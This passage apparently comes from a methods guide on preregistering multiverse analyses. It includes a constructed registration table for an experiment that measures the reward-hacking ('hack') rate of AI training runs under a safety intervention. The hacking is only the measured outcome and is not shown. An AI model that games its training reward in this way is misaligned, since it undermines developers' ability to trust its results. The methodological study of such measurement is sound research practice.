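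Short and colleagues argue that a multiverse analysis still needs preregistration, although some researchers assume that reporting everything makes it unnecessary. A team that lists its options after seeing the data can drop any that look bad. Short and colleagues recommend registering the options, the reasons for including them, the combinations ruled out and the way the team will interpret the results. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues advise registering a preferred analysis as well. The team then bases its conclusion on that analysis and uses the multiverse to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

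The team in the constructed example could have added the following to its registration.

Constructed registration: multiverse

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary analysis | Paired t-test on steps 301 to 400, all six seeds. It alone decides the verdict. |
| Windows | Steps 301 to 400; whole run. Report them as answers to separate questions. |
| Tests | Paired; equal-variance. |
| Same in every analysis | All twelve runs, one detector, no exclusions for odd learning curves. |
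| Ruled out | Subsets of the seeds; the checkpoint with the lowest hack rate. |
| Joint test | Median effect of the four analyses, compared over all 64 swaps of labels within seeds, two-sided. |
| Later additions | Allowed if labelled as such. They do not enter the joint test. |

The last entry is necessary because nobody thinks of every option in one sitting, as Simonsohn and colleagues admit about their own lists. A reviewer may well suggest a third window that the team finds sensible. The team can then report it beside the others, and readers can see that it was added later.

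If a multiverse includes new training runs, the registration also has to fix the settings, the seeds for each one and a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro mentions three: a specification curve, a statistical model that pools the settings, and a worst-case summary. The worst case is often the most relevant for a safety intervention, since a developer wants to know whether it fails under any ordinary settings. With few seeds per setting, however, the worst observed result will exaggerate how bad the worst setting is, just as the best of several noisy results looks too good. The team should therefore retrain at the worst setting with new seeds before concluding that the intervention fails there.
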